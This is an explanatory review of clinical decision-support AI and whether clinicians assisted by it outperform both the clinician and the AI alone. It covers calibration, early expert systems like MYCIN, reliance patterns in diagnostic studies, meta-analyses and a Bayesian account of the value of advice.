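# Clinical AI that doctors can question, revise and learn from

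## Clinical AI and the shared decision

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patient data to estimate what illness a patient has, how it will develop or which treatment would suit them. In most uses the software advises and a clinician decides, so the quality of care depends on the decision the two reach together. Researchers call it complementarity when the assisted clinician performs better than either the clinician or the AI alone. Achieving this depends a good deal on whether the clinician can find out the reasons for the advice, challenge it, correct it and learn from it.

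### A patient with breathlessness

A 68-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after three days of worsening breathlessness. She has a cough, a slight fever and swollen ankles, and she had a heart attack six years ago. Before any test result comes back, the physician has a short list of possible causes, called a differential diagnosis. It contains pneumonia (a lung infection), heart failure (the heart pumps too weakly and fluid backs up into the lungs) and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lung).

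The chest X-ray shows a hazy patch at the base of the right lung, which infection or fluid can cause. The physician has to act without knowing the cause, and intravenous fluids, which may help in a severe infection, can make heart failure worse. The physician starts antibiotics, adds a drug that clears fluid and orders a scan to look for a clot.

A system's output can enter at almost any point in this sequence. When the patient arrives, a model can estimate the risk of deterioration from pulse, temperature and oxygen level. Another system can propose a differential from the nurse's note, before or after the physician has formed one. An image model can mark the hazy patch and estimate the probability of pneumonia, but it has only the image and no information about the ankles. Once the physician has a plan, a system can comment on it, and other software can draft the note that records it.

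### Predictive models and language models

Two kinds of system produce these outputs. The first, a predictive model, takes a fixed type of input, such as an X-ray or a set of blood results, and returns a probability or a label for one question. Its developers train it on past cases with known answers. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe how such models moved from variables people selected by hand to patterns neural networks learn directly from images and signals. Even after that change, developers mostly built each model for a single clinical purpose.

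A language model learns from very large amounts of text and responds in text, so a clinician can describe a case to it in ordinary words and ask follow-up questions. The 2026 review *A roadmap for medical large language models* describes the model's role in a case discussion as writing structured summaries, flagging missing or conflicting information and outlining plausible diagnoses. For the breathless patient, it might flag that nobody has recorded whether she has been on a long flight, which affects the chance of a clot.

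The two kinds of system fail in different ways. A "70%" beside an X-ray gives the physician very little to question, while a paragraph of reasoning gives plenty, but fluent text isn't necessarily well reasoned. Baydili and colleagues warn that generated text can leave out a critical alternative, build on a false premise or express more certainty than the evidence allows. If the physician types "patient with pneumonia, which antibiotic?", a model may name a suitable antibiotic without mentioning the heart. The distinction between the two kinds is also becoming less clear, since newer systems combine images with text, and some can look up evidence and carry out several steps by themselves.

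### Probability, calibration and accuracy

An X-ray model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match frequencies. Of all the patients it gives a 70% probability of pneumonia, for example, about 70 in 100 turn out to have it. The 70% can be right for a group in this sense, but it can hardly be right or wrong for one patient, since she either has pneumonia or does not.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and computing it from probabilities requires a cut-off. In a hypothetical group of ten patients, seven have pneumonia. Model A gives each patient a 70% probability of pneumonia, and model B gives each 99%. With a cut-off of 50%, both models classify all ten patients as having pneumonia, so both are 70% accurate. Only model A is calibrated, because its probability matches the share of patients who have pneumonia. A physician who believed model B would stop considering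 heart failure for all ten patients, although three of them do not have pneumonia.

The gap between the two measures matters because treatment decisions seldom depend on whether a probability is above 50%. If leaving pneumonia untreated does nine times as much harm as giving unnecessary antibiotics, treating is the better choice when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of pneumonia. This is true whenever *p* is above 10%. Suppose 15% of a group of patients have pneumonia, and a calibrated model returns 15% for the group while a badly calibrated one returns 5%. At the 50% cut-off, both models give the label "no pneumonia" and have identical accuracy, but a physician who trusts the 5% estimate withholds antibiotics from a group that should get them.

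Calibration is not enough by itself either. If 20 out of 100 breathless patients have pneumonia, a model that returns 20% for everybody is perfectly calibrated, and it cannot tell one patient from another. (A model that answers "no pneumonia" every time would be 80% accurate in the same group and would find no cases.)

The setting also changes what a result means. Suppose a model flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia and clears 90% of those who do not. Among 1,000 emergency patients, 200 of whom have pneumonia, it flags 180 correctly and 80 wrongly, so 69% of the flagged patients have the disease. In a general practice where only 20 patients in 1,000 have it, the same model flags 18 correctly and 98 wrongly, so about 16% of the flagged patients have the disease, although the model's accuracy is still 90%. This is why Baydili and colleagues argue that a model's value depends on the model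 itself, how common the disease is, the cut-off and the consequences of each type of error.

### Written cases and real patients

Many experiments on clinicians and AI use vignettes, written cases that stand in for real patients. Every participant judges the same case, and the researchers know the answer. But whoever wrote the vignette has already done much of the diagnostic work. A vignette of the breathless patient would mention her swollen ankles, whereas in the emergency department somebody has to think to look at them. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, Randolph Miller (2010) describes how a doctor making a diagnosis draws out a history and test results in sequence, sometimes over a long period, and sometimes tries a treatment to see whether the patient responds.

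Miller had learned this from INTERNIST-1, which he, Jack Myers and Harry Pople developed at the University of Pittsburgh from the early 1970s. The program covered all of general internal medicine. In 1982 the three published a test of it on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It performed impressively, but the test also showed that it could represent little of how an illness unfolds over time. It described a patient with appendicitis, whose pain had moved across the abdomen within hours, the same way as a patient with Crohn's disease, whose pain had lasted far longer, except that one entry read "acute" and the other "chronic".

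A correct diagnosis improves a patient's outcome only if the physician believes it and acts on it in time, and the treatment works. Baydili and colleagues argue that high accuracy on stored past cases does not establish that a system is useful in diagnosis, and that showing this takes studies that follow new patients and measure the effect on their care. A vignette score is evidence about judgment on written cases. That judgment may well carry over to the ward, but this has to be tested.

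### Programs that doctors could question

For about fifty years, people have wanted systems that doctors can question and correct. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, diagnosed serious infections and recommended antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules, eventually about 450, that physicians had helped to write. One rule was that if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

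*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The user types WHY to learn the purpose of the question, and the program prints the rule it is trying to apply. The organism is already known to be a Gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen, and if the infection did not start in hospital, the organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. When the user types WHY again, the program explains why it needs to know the family. The command HOW asks for the basis of a conclusion. When the user asks how the program established the organism's behaviour with oxygen, it cites another rule and the weights that rule produced. When the user asks about the Gram stain, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question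 at which the user entered it. The answers to both commands come from the rules the program is actually running.

The 0.8 measured how strongly an expert would believe the conclusion if the premises were certain. MYCIN's weights were not meant as probabilities, though they look like them. They were not claimed to be calibrated, in the sense that nobody could infer from the 0.8 that 80 in 100 such organisms would be *Neisseria*.

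TEIRESIAS, a companion program to MYCIN by Randall Davis, let a medical expert repair a faulty rule without a programmer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes a session in which MYCIN has named two likely bacteria and the expert objects that one of them, *Pseudomonas*, should not be there. TEIRESIAS displays the rule responsible, which applied only because the organism's family was unknown. The expert answers that the family should have been known. TEIRESIAS then lists the two rules that could have supplied it and marks the clause on which each one failed. The expert judges both rules correct, which means one is missing, and types in a new rule. TEIRESIAS at first misreads the rule's two conditions as four, and the expert edits the result.

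Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule from MYCIN beforehand, so the session demonstrates the mechanism but leaves open how often a doctor would find a fault that nobody had planted. It also relied on Davis's stated assumption that an expert could understand the program's reasoning well enough to see what to change, and could express medical knowledge as rules. The neural networks behind current systems store what they have learned in millions or billions of numerical weights, and they contain no written rule that a doctor could read and delete.

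William Clancey's program GUIDON used the same rules to teach. A student played the consultant on a case that MYCIN had already solved, and GUIDON compared the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's and criticised the differences. Clancey pointed out in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (1979) that simply letting students type WHY and HOW would have been a slow way to learn, because they would have had to ask an exhaustive series of questions to uncover all the reasoning. More importantly, Clancey found that the rules were not sufficient for teaching. They recorded what to conclude but not the justification, so Clancey added one layer of material to support individual rules and another to group rules into patterns. Clancey also proposed a strict test of learning, which was whether students given new and difficult cases look for the relevant data and draw appropriate conclusions.

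Perry Miller (1983), whose work was unrelated to INTERNIST-1, objected in *Medical Plan-Analysis* that programs which imitate a doctor's decision end up telling doctors how to practise medicine. His ATTENDING system instead started from an anaesthetist's own plan for a patient and discussed its risks and the trade-offs between them. Its only reported use was experimental, in teaching trainee anaesthetists. Rennels and Miller (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence Research in Anesthesia and Intensive Care*, called the approach critiquing and saw its merit in building the explanation around the physician's own thinking. Several systems of the 2020s again comment on a clinician's plan.

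### The "Greek oracle"

Hardly any of this work reached patients. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, acknowledges that the program was never routinely used in patient care, and Rennels and Miller described the systems they surveyed as research prototypes.

Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, put part of the blame on the design, and their criticism applied equally to Miller's own INTERNIST-1. By an oracle they meant a machine that a doctor consults by answering its questions and then receiving its verdict. Edward Shortliffe agreed in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (1991), even though he had been the main author of MYCIN. He summarised the complaint as two faults. The design wasted the physician's skill in observing patients, and it gave the user too little control over how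 the program's knowledge was applied to the case. The second fault is easy to overlook in MYCIN because a doctor could ask for the reason behind every question, but the program still chose the questions.

A full INTERNIST-1 analysis also took 60 to 90 minutes of a clinician's time, and Miller recalls the team realising that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case gets difficult. Its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), offered a set of small tools that worked in seconds or minutes. One let the user enter a diagnosis and have it criticised. If the physician in the emergency department had entered pneumonia, QMR would have listed the patient's findings that pneumonia explains, the findings expected in pneumonia that she lacks, and the findings not yet recorded that would be good to check next.

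The new design also changed what studies needed to measure. In *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, Randolph Miller (2002) argued that the user and the program should each do better with the other's help than alone, so studies should test the two together. The same lecture includes an early warning that physicians may not read the reasons a program gives them. In a 1980 study by Clement McDonald and colleagues, computer reminders made physicians more likely to respond to clinical events that might need correcting. Adding references to the medical literature did not raise the response rate further, and the physicians read none of the cited articles, although reprints were immediately available.

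### Reviewing AI output in 2026

Clinicians now see AI output in their ordinary work, often without having asked for it. This may be a mark on an X-ray, a warning that a patient is at risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or a drafted message to a patient. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to AI reviewer, who accepts, rejects or revises the output. Reviewers often know little about how the system produced it.

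How a physician reviews an AI output depends on what kind of output it is. With the marked X-ray, the physician looks at the hazy patch again and weighs the model's probability against the patient's ankles and old heart attack. Ambient documentation tools record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft a note from it, and the physician has to compare each statement in the draft with what the patient said. If the draft says "no leg swelling" because the subject never came up, only someone who remembers the examination will notice. AHRQ points out that people remember information better when they have produced it themselves, so a clinician who no longer writes the notes may remember less about the patient and have less to check the draft against.

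The arrangement also relies on people to review consistently, and AHRQ doubts that they always do, especially when a system is wrong so rarely that their vigilance fades. Systems that act in several steps give reviewers more to check. If such a system gathers the evidence, selects the tests and proposes a diagnosis for the breathless patient, the physician has to review both the diagnosis and the choice of tests, including whether the system left out a scan for a clot.

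## What counts as complementary performance

A hospital has evidence of augmentation when its physicians diagnose pneumonia more accurately with an X-ray model than without it. But the model alone might be more accurate than the physicians using it, in which case the hospital is losing some correct diagnoses by having physicians make the final decision.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that this was the usual result in earlier experiments that gave people AI predictions with explanations. In one experiment, on predicting dangerously low blood oxygen, people scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the AI, while the AI alone scored 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Bansal and colleagues argued that researchers should aim for complementarity, which they called complementary team performance.

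### Complementarity and augmentation

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, state the definition in terms of loss, which is the average error over a set of cases with known answers. Complementarity holds when

*L*(assisted clinician) < min{*L*(clinician alone), *L*(AI alone)}.

Performance is complementary only if the assisted clinician's loss is lower than both the clinician's alone and the AI's alone, so a tie with the better one does not count. Augmentation requires only that *L*(assisted clinician) < *L*(clinician alone).

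The simplest loss is the share of wrong answers, but the choice of loss can change whether a result counts as complementarity. Suppose that among 100 breathless patients the clinician alone makes 15 errors, the AI alone makes 10 and the assisted clinician makes 12. By this count, the result is augmentation without complementarity. Suppose also that all 10 of the AI's errors are missed pneumonias. The clinician alone misses 4 pneumonias and gives unnecessary antibiotics to 11 patients, while the assisted clinician misses 2 and gives them to 10. If a missed pneumonia does nine times as much harm as unnecessary antibiotics, the losses are 47 for the clinician, 90 for the AI and 28 for the assisted clinician, so the same decisions now count as complementarity.

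Hemmer and colleagues also measure how much of the possible gain a team achieves. In their example of 25 cases, the AI gets 13 wrong and the human gets 15 wrong, so the most a team could gain over the AI is 13 cases. The human alone has the right answer to 8 of these, and the team could get them by choosing the right one of the two answers. Neither has the right answer to the other 5, so the team could get those only by working out a new answer. For example, if a physician suspects pneumonia and a system proposes a clot, comparing the evidence for each might lead the team to heart failure.

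The imagined team in the example makes 9 errors, 4 fewer than the AI alone. It corrects 6 of the AI's errors, 3 on cases the human had right and 3 on cases both had wrong, but it also gets 2 cases wrong that the AI had right on its own. The total doesn't show those 2 new errors, and a hospital trying to improve the arrangement would want to know about them.

### The eight reliance patterns

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) do this accounting for yes-or-no questions. They sort every decision into one of eight reliance patterns, based on whether the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were each right. The table shows how often each pattern occurred in two of the studies they analysed, one in which radiologists classified knee lesions on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans and another in which endoscopists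 diagnosed bowel lesions from video clips.

| Clinician's first answer | AI's answer | Final decision | Name of the pattern | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance | 82 | 1,126 |
| wrong | wrong | right | beneficial under-reliance | 1 | 245 |
| wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance | 238 | 251 |
| wrong | right | right | beneficial over-reliance | 46 | 827 |
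| right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance | 21 | 540 |
| right | wrong | right | beneficial self-reliance | 202 | 954 |
| right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance | 11 | 173 |
| right | right | right | beneficial reliance | 947 | 6,464 |

Campagner and colleagues link detrimental self-reliance to self-anchoring, where clinicians keep their own wrong judgment although the system gave the right answer. They link detrimental over-reliance to automation bias, where clinicians abandon a correct judgment because the system gave a wrong one. The counts show only what happened, not why. An endoscopist who dropped a right answer may have been swayed by the AI or may have noticed something on a second viewing.

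### How disagreements decide the result

We assume for now that when the clinician and the AI agree, the final decision is the answer they share. The assisted clinician's decisions then differ from the AI's only when the clinician overrides it. On a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right and the other wrong whenever they disagree, so each override either corrects an AI error or introduces a new one. The assisted clinician is therefore more accurate than the AI alone exactly when correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones.

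The assisted clinician likewise differs from the clinician alone only where the clinician switches to the AI's answer, so assistance improves accuracy exactly when correct switches outnumber mistaken ones. Campagner and colleagues prove that complementarity requires both conditions, which they call human correction and algorithmic correction.

In the knee study, radiologists made 46 correct switches and 21 mistaken ones, so the advice improved their accuracy. But they also made 202 correct overrides and 238 mistaken ones, which left them less accurate than the AI alone. The radiologists alone were 76% accurate, the AI alone 80% and the assisted radiologists 77%, which is augmentation only. In the colorectal study, endoscopists made more correct switches than mistaken ones (827 to 540) and more correct overrides than mistaken ones (954 to 251). The endoscopists alone were 77% accurate and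 the AI alone 73%, and together they reached 80%, higher than either alone.

The colorectal study does not strictly meet the assumption about agreement, because in 418 decisions the endoscopist and the AI gave the same answer and the endoscopist then switched to the other one. The switch was right in 245 cases and wrong in 173. Campagner and colleagues therefore give a more general condition, which adds the net effect of these switches to both comparisons. With the net gain of 72 correct decisions included, the assisted endoscopists made 775 more correct decisions than the AI and 359 more than they had made alone.

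Complementarity differs from appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and disregarding it when it is wrong. Campagner and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if clinicians do each more often than not. Suppose a clinician and an AI disagree on 100 cases, and the AI is right in 80 of them. The clinician follows the AI in 50 of those 80 and keeps the right answer in 12 of the other 20. Reliance is appropriate by this standard, but the final decisions are right in only 62 cases, compared with 80 for the AI alone, because the clinician made 30 mistaken overrides and 12 correct ones. A clinician working with a much better AI has to be very selective about overriding it to improve on its decisions.

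### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Five of the studies used simulated AI advice instead of output from a working model. The last two columns below, computed from the published counts, show how often clinicians abandoned a correct answer when the AI was wrong, and how often they rejected correct advice when their own answer was wrong.

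| Study | AI | Clinician alone | AI alone | Assisted clinician | Right answers dropped | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 21 of 223 (9%) | 238 of 284 (84%) |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 12 of 83 (14%) | 102 of 173 (59%) |
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy | simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 75 of 485 (15%) | 649 of 1,025 (63%) |
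| Small-bowel inflammation | simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 61 of 397 (15%) | 350 of 534 (66%) |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 141 of 635 (22%) | 345 of 519 (66%) |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | working | 79% | 78% | 88% | 5 of 50 (10%) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Colorectal lesions | working | 77% | 73% | 80% | 540 of 1,494 (36%) | 251 of 1,078 (23%) |

The first four studies show augmentation and the last three show complementarity. The ulcerative colitis study confirms that complementarity can occur without appropriate reliance. Its clinicians rejected correct advice two times out of three, but they overrode the AI correctly more often (494 times) than mistakenly (345 times).

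In all four failures, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which users rely too much on a strong AI and lose the habit of correcting it. They recommend designs that make people think harder before accepting an answer.

Their own counts do not support this account very well. If clinicians in the four failed studies had relied on the AI too much, they would have given up many right answers. They gave up between 9% and 15%, and they rejected between 59% and 84% of the right advice they needed. In absolute terms, they lost 169 decisions by dropping right answers and 1,339 by rejecting right advice. Even if they had never dropped a right answer, three of the four studies would still have failed. The knee radiologists, for instance, would have had 223 correct overrides against the same 238 mistaken ones. (The exception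 is the small-bowel study, which fell short of the AI alone by only 21 decisions out of 4,480.)

A simpler explanation is that a stronger AI gives clinicians fewer errors to correct and more correct advice to reject, so the same reluctance to change their minds lowers accuracy more. The colorectal endoscopists were much more willing to change their minds. They abandoned correct answers four times as often as the knee radiologists did, but rejected correct advice far less often. If the radiologists had done both at the endoscopists' rates, their accuracy would have been about 84%, above the AI's 80%. Because those rates come from a different task and a different AI, the calculation shows only that accepting more advice can improve accuracy even if more of the wrong advice is accepted too.

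The studies cannot establish why clinicians kept their answers. Having to commit to a diagnosis first may have made them reluctant to change it. The simulated advice may also have been less convincing than a real system's, and its errors may not have resembled those of a working model. All four cases without complementarity used simulated advice, while both working systems produced complementarity, so the effect of the AI's strength is hard to separate from the effect of using simulated or real advice. The largest gain, in the spinal study, comes from 288 decisions about only 12 images.

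### The average across experiments

The same division between strong and weak AI appears in a much larger set of experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, whose participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons, or effect sizes, each expressed as Hedges' *g*. This is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and it puts accuracy, error and quality scores on a common scale.

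People with AI did better than people alone (average *g* 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (−0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). Augmentation was therefore common, but complementarity was absent on average. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies reporting augmentation, which may inflate the 0.64 figure, but they found no signs of a similar bias in the −0.23 figure.

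These averages combine very different results. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers tested different tasks with the same interface, the same kind of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's advice.

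That may be true, but part of the difference follows almost arithmetically from how accurate the person and the AI are to begin with. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A person who starts out better than the AI needs only a few useful corrections to beat both their own unaided performance and the AI's, whereas one who starts far behind has to accept a lot of correct advice just to match the AI. Bansal and colleagues controlled for this by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Across 1,626 people judging beer reviews, book reviews and law-school admission questions, they found complementarity in every condition with AI advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) expresses the point in a mathematical model, in which complementarity is possible only if an improving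 AI becomes good enough to help a person before it becomes good enough to replace them.

The type of task also mattered. When people chose among fixed options, which made up about 85% of the effect sizes, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When people created something, such as text or images, the average effect was positive (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes it could not be distinguished from zero. Most diagnostic experiments resemble the decision tasks, while drafting a clinical note is closer to the creation tasks. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

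Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this picture is too pessimistic. ("Synergy" here means complementarity.) They re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. The average *g* was −0.31 when people received explanations without feedback and 0.30 when they received both, although the interval for the second figure ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

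Feedback plausibly helps, because people who never learn the right answer have little basis for judging when to trust the AI. But none of the experiments varied only the feedback, so those that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Feedback is also slower and less certain in a hospital than in a laboratory, and an emergency physician may never learn a patient's final diagnosis.

Most of the 2024 evidence came from older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) now provide an update for generative systems, which include language models, in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents search for new experiments, read them and extract the results, and the analysis reruns on a schedule. The October 26, 2026 release covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. The average effect is 0.53 for augmentation and −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) for complementarity.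 The complementarity average is based on the 171 effect sizes for which researchers had also tested the AI alone.

More capable systems have therefore not removed the shortfall, which may have grown, though the intervals for the two analyses overlap. The new analysis also found that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of this kind, but only three of its experiments assigned the parts in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the new association as a hypothesis for experiments to test, since studies that divide the work may differ in other respects. They also warn that the agents can miss or misread studies. Their own checks covered 30 papers at each of three stages.

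### Time, cost and reliability

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that complementarity alone is a poor standard for judging a system. Nobody can calculate it without knowing the right answers, so it cannot tell a physician whether to follow the AI for the next patient. It is also relative to how well the clinician and the AI perform separately, so if each is right half the time, they achieve complementarity by being right 55% of the time together. An improvement in the overall figure can hide worse results for one group of patients. The definition also leaves out the time and effort the gain requires, and there is no settled theory of why complementarity arises.

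A perfect AI would make complementarity impossible, because nobody can do better than zero errors. A clinician who simply accepted its answers would still be giving patients excellent advice. Failing the complementarity test therefore doesn't always mean that something is wrong with the care.

Their repair draws on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They treat the clinician and the AI working together as one such process and ask when a patient, who sees neither the data nor the discussion, has good reason to accept its result. Past complementarity is one sign that the process is reliable. Other evidence includes whether the developers tested the system on the right kinds of patients, whether the clinicians know the system's typical errors and whether the hospital monitors it after every update.

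For cost, they propose a net gain:

net gain = Δ − λ*c*.

Δ is the reduction in loss compared with the better of the clinician and the AI, *c* is the cost of working together, and λ is the smallest reduction in loss the institution will accept per unit of cost. In the colorectal study, Δ is about 0.034 errors per case. Suppose consulting the AI took one extra minute per case. The net gain would be positive for a hospital that wanted at least one error avoided per hour of extra time (λ = 1/60, or about 0.017), but negative for one that wanted an error avoided every 20 minutes (λ = 0.05).

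The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but the result depends on λ. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that hospitals might set λ high because staff time is expensive there. But the more harm an error would do, the more time it is worth spending to avoid it, which argues for a low λ unless the loss already counts serious errors more heavily. Ferrario and colleagues do require institutions to publish and justify the value they choose.

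Their answer to the problem of timing is more convincing, partly because the same problem arises outside complementarity. Doctors also know the accuracy of a laboratory test only from past patients, and they use it sensibly for new ones. It is harder to say how long the record of past performance stays valid. The record covers particular clinicians using a particular version of a system in a particular way, so a hospital that replaces its model has to collect the evidence again. To do that, it needs the clinician's unaided answer as well as the final decision, and it can't get an unaided answer if the physician sees the AI's mark on the X-ray before forming a view.

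The repair lacks a rule for combining the evidence. Two hospitals could fill in the same checklist, weigh the items differently and disagree about whether the process is reliable. A hospital deciding whether its clinicians should review an AI's answers still has to compare the losses of the clinician alone, the AI alone and the two together, as in the original definition. Ferrario and colleagues include all three losses in their checklist. In the experiments on generative AI, researchers measured the AI alone for only about 9% of the effect sizes.

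## Different information and different errors

A clinician who makes more errors than an AI can still correct some of the AI's errors if the two do not always err on the same patients. To do so, the clinician needs some way to tell which cases the AI gets wrong, and sometimes a single fact about the patient is enough.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in the 1950s. A formula predicts, from facts such as age and personality, that a professor has a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone sensible who then learned that the professor had just broken a leg would disregard the prediction, because broken legs are so rare that the formula doesn't include them.

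A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. New evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which here is how common the evidence is among people who go out divided by how common it is among people who stay at home. To reverse the prediction, the new fact must therefore be more than nine times as common among people who stay at home. A fresh fracture easily meets that threshold. If the professor only looked tired, and tiredness were twice as common among people who stay at home, the odds would fall to 9 to 2, which is still an 82% chance of going.

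Suppose an X-ray model gives the breathless patient a 90% probability of pneumonia, and the physician finds an X-ray from two years ago with exactly the same hazy patch. This is close to the broken-leg example, because an old scar would explain the patch and the model did not have the earlier image. A vague feeling that the patient doesn't look like she has pneumonia is closer to the example of the tired professor.

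The broken-leg example justifies overriding the model when the clinician can establish a fact reliably, its meaning is nearly certain and the model lacks it. It does not justify preferring clinical judgment in general. Meehl reviewed the studies available in 1954 and concluded that they strongly favoured statistical prediction. *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, a later review of his work, finds that this conclusion has held up extremely well. Meehl also came to think that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions to it.

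### Where the differences come from

*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways people and models come to differ, including their access to information and their experience. A doctor can see and touch the patient, and much of what the doctor notices is hard to turn into data. A model learns from a huge number of cases with the same limited set of facts about each, whereas a clinician has met far fewer patients but knows about much else in life.

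People and models also process information differently. People readily look for causes and can learn from one or two examples. This helps with an unusual patient but can lead them to mistake coincidence for cause. Models are better at detecting small numerical differences and patterns across many cases.

A model may also have learned to predict the wrong thing. Rastogi and colleagues cite a hospital tool that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how much care they needed, which led to worse decisions for Black patients than for white patients. More data of the same kind would not have corrected this, but a clinician thinking about need might have noticed it. If the model lacks the earlier X-ray, however, the hospital could supply it, and the clinician would lose that advantage.

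### What advice adds

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a precise account of how much an AI's advice is worth to a particular clinician. The value *v* of some information is the largest reduction in expected loss that somebody could achieve by using it. If *H* is what the clinician knows and *A* is the AI's output, the marginal value of the AI is

*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*).

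The value that an AI's output adds for a clinician is the value of having both the output and what the clinician already knows, minus the value of what the clinician already knows. This added value can be much larger or much smaller than the value of the output alone.

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000. The clinician and the AI each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who do not, and their errors are unrelated. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%. If treatment is worth its risks only above 50%, one flag would never change the decision and so has no value alone, but two together identify patients who should be treated.

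An AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may be very useful to a beginner but add almost nothing for the expert. A new version can score higher on a test by getting better at spotting findings the expert could already see. This is one reason a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it will help.

The marginal value is also only what a clinician would gain by using the advice perfectly. In this framework, for common measures of loss such as squared error, the actual benefit provably equals the marginal value minus a penalty for using the advice badly. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the clinician does worse with the advice than without it.

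### Counting the same evidence twice

The framework examines the penalty from correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Suppose 10% of patients like the breathless woman have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. The physician and the AI both have the result of a blood test, which has a likelihood ratio of 4. The physician has also heard crackles in her lung, with a likelihood ratio of 2, and the AI has found a pattern in her records, with a likelihood ratio of 3. We assume the three findings are otherwise unrelated, so we can multiply their ratios.

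| Evidence used | Odds of pneumonia | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone: test and crackles | 1/9 × 4 × 2 = 8/9 | 47% |
| AI alone: test and pattern | 1/9 × 4 × 3 = 12/9 | 57% |
| Everything, with the test counted once | 1/9 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 24/9 | 73% |
| Everything, with the test counted twice | 1/9 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 96/9 | 91% |

The AI reports 57%, which means its evidence has multiplied the original odds by 12. A physician who treats this as independent evidence multiplies their own odds by 12 and arrives at 91%. But a factor of 4 came from the blood test, which the physician had already counted, so the AI's new evidence should multiply the physician's odds by only 3.

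If the next step were a risky procedure worthwhile only above 80%, the mistake would lead the physician to perform it when they should not. Double counting can also make a physician too reassured. If the test had pointed the other way, with a likelihood ratio of 1/4, the correct probability would be 14% and the double-counted one 4%. Using the 10% threshold for antibiotics from the earlier example, the physician would wrongly withhold them.

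To avoid the error, the physician has to know that the AI used the blood test and roughly how much weight it gave the result, but can't tell either from the 57%.

### Three levels of overlap

Information overlap is the share of what the AI knows about a case that the clinician already knows. If the AI draws on ten equally informative clues and the clinician has six of them, the overlap is 60%. *A Bayesian Framework* works out what happens at each level of overlap when the clinician ignores it completely. It treats the illness as a quantity to estimate, such as severity, and measures each source's strength by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors.

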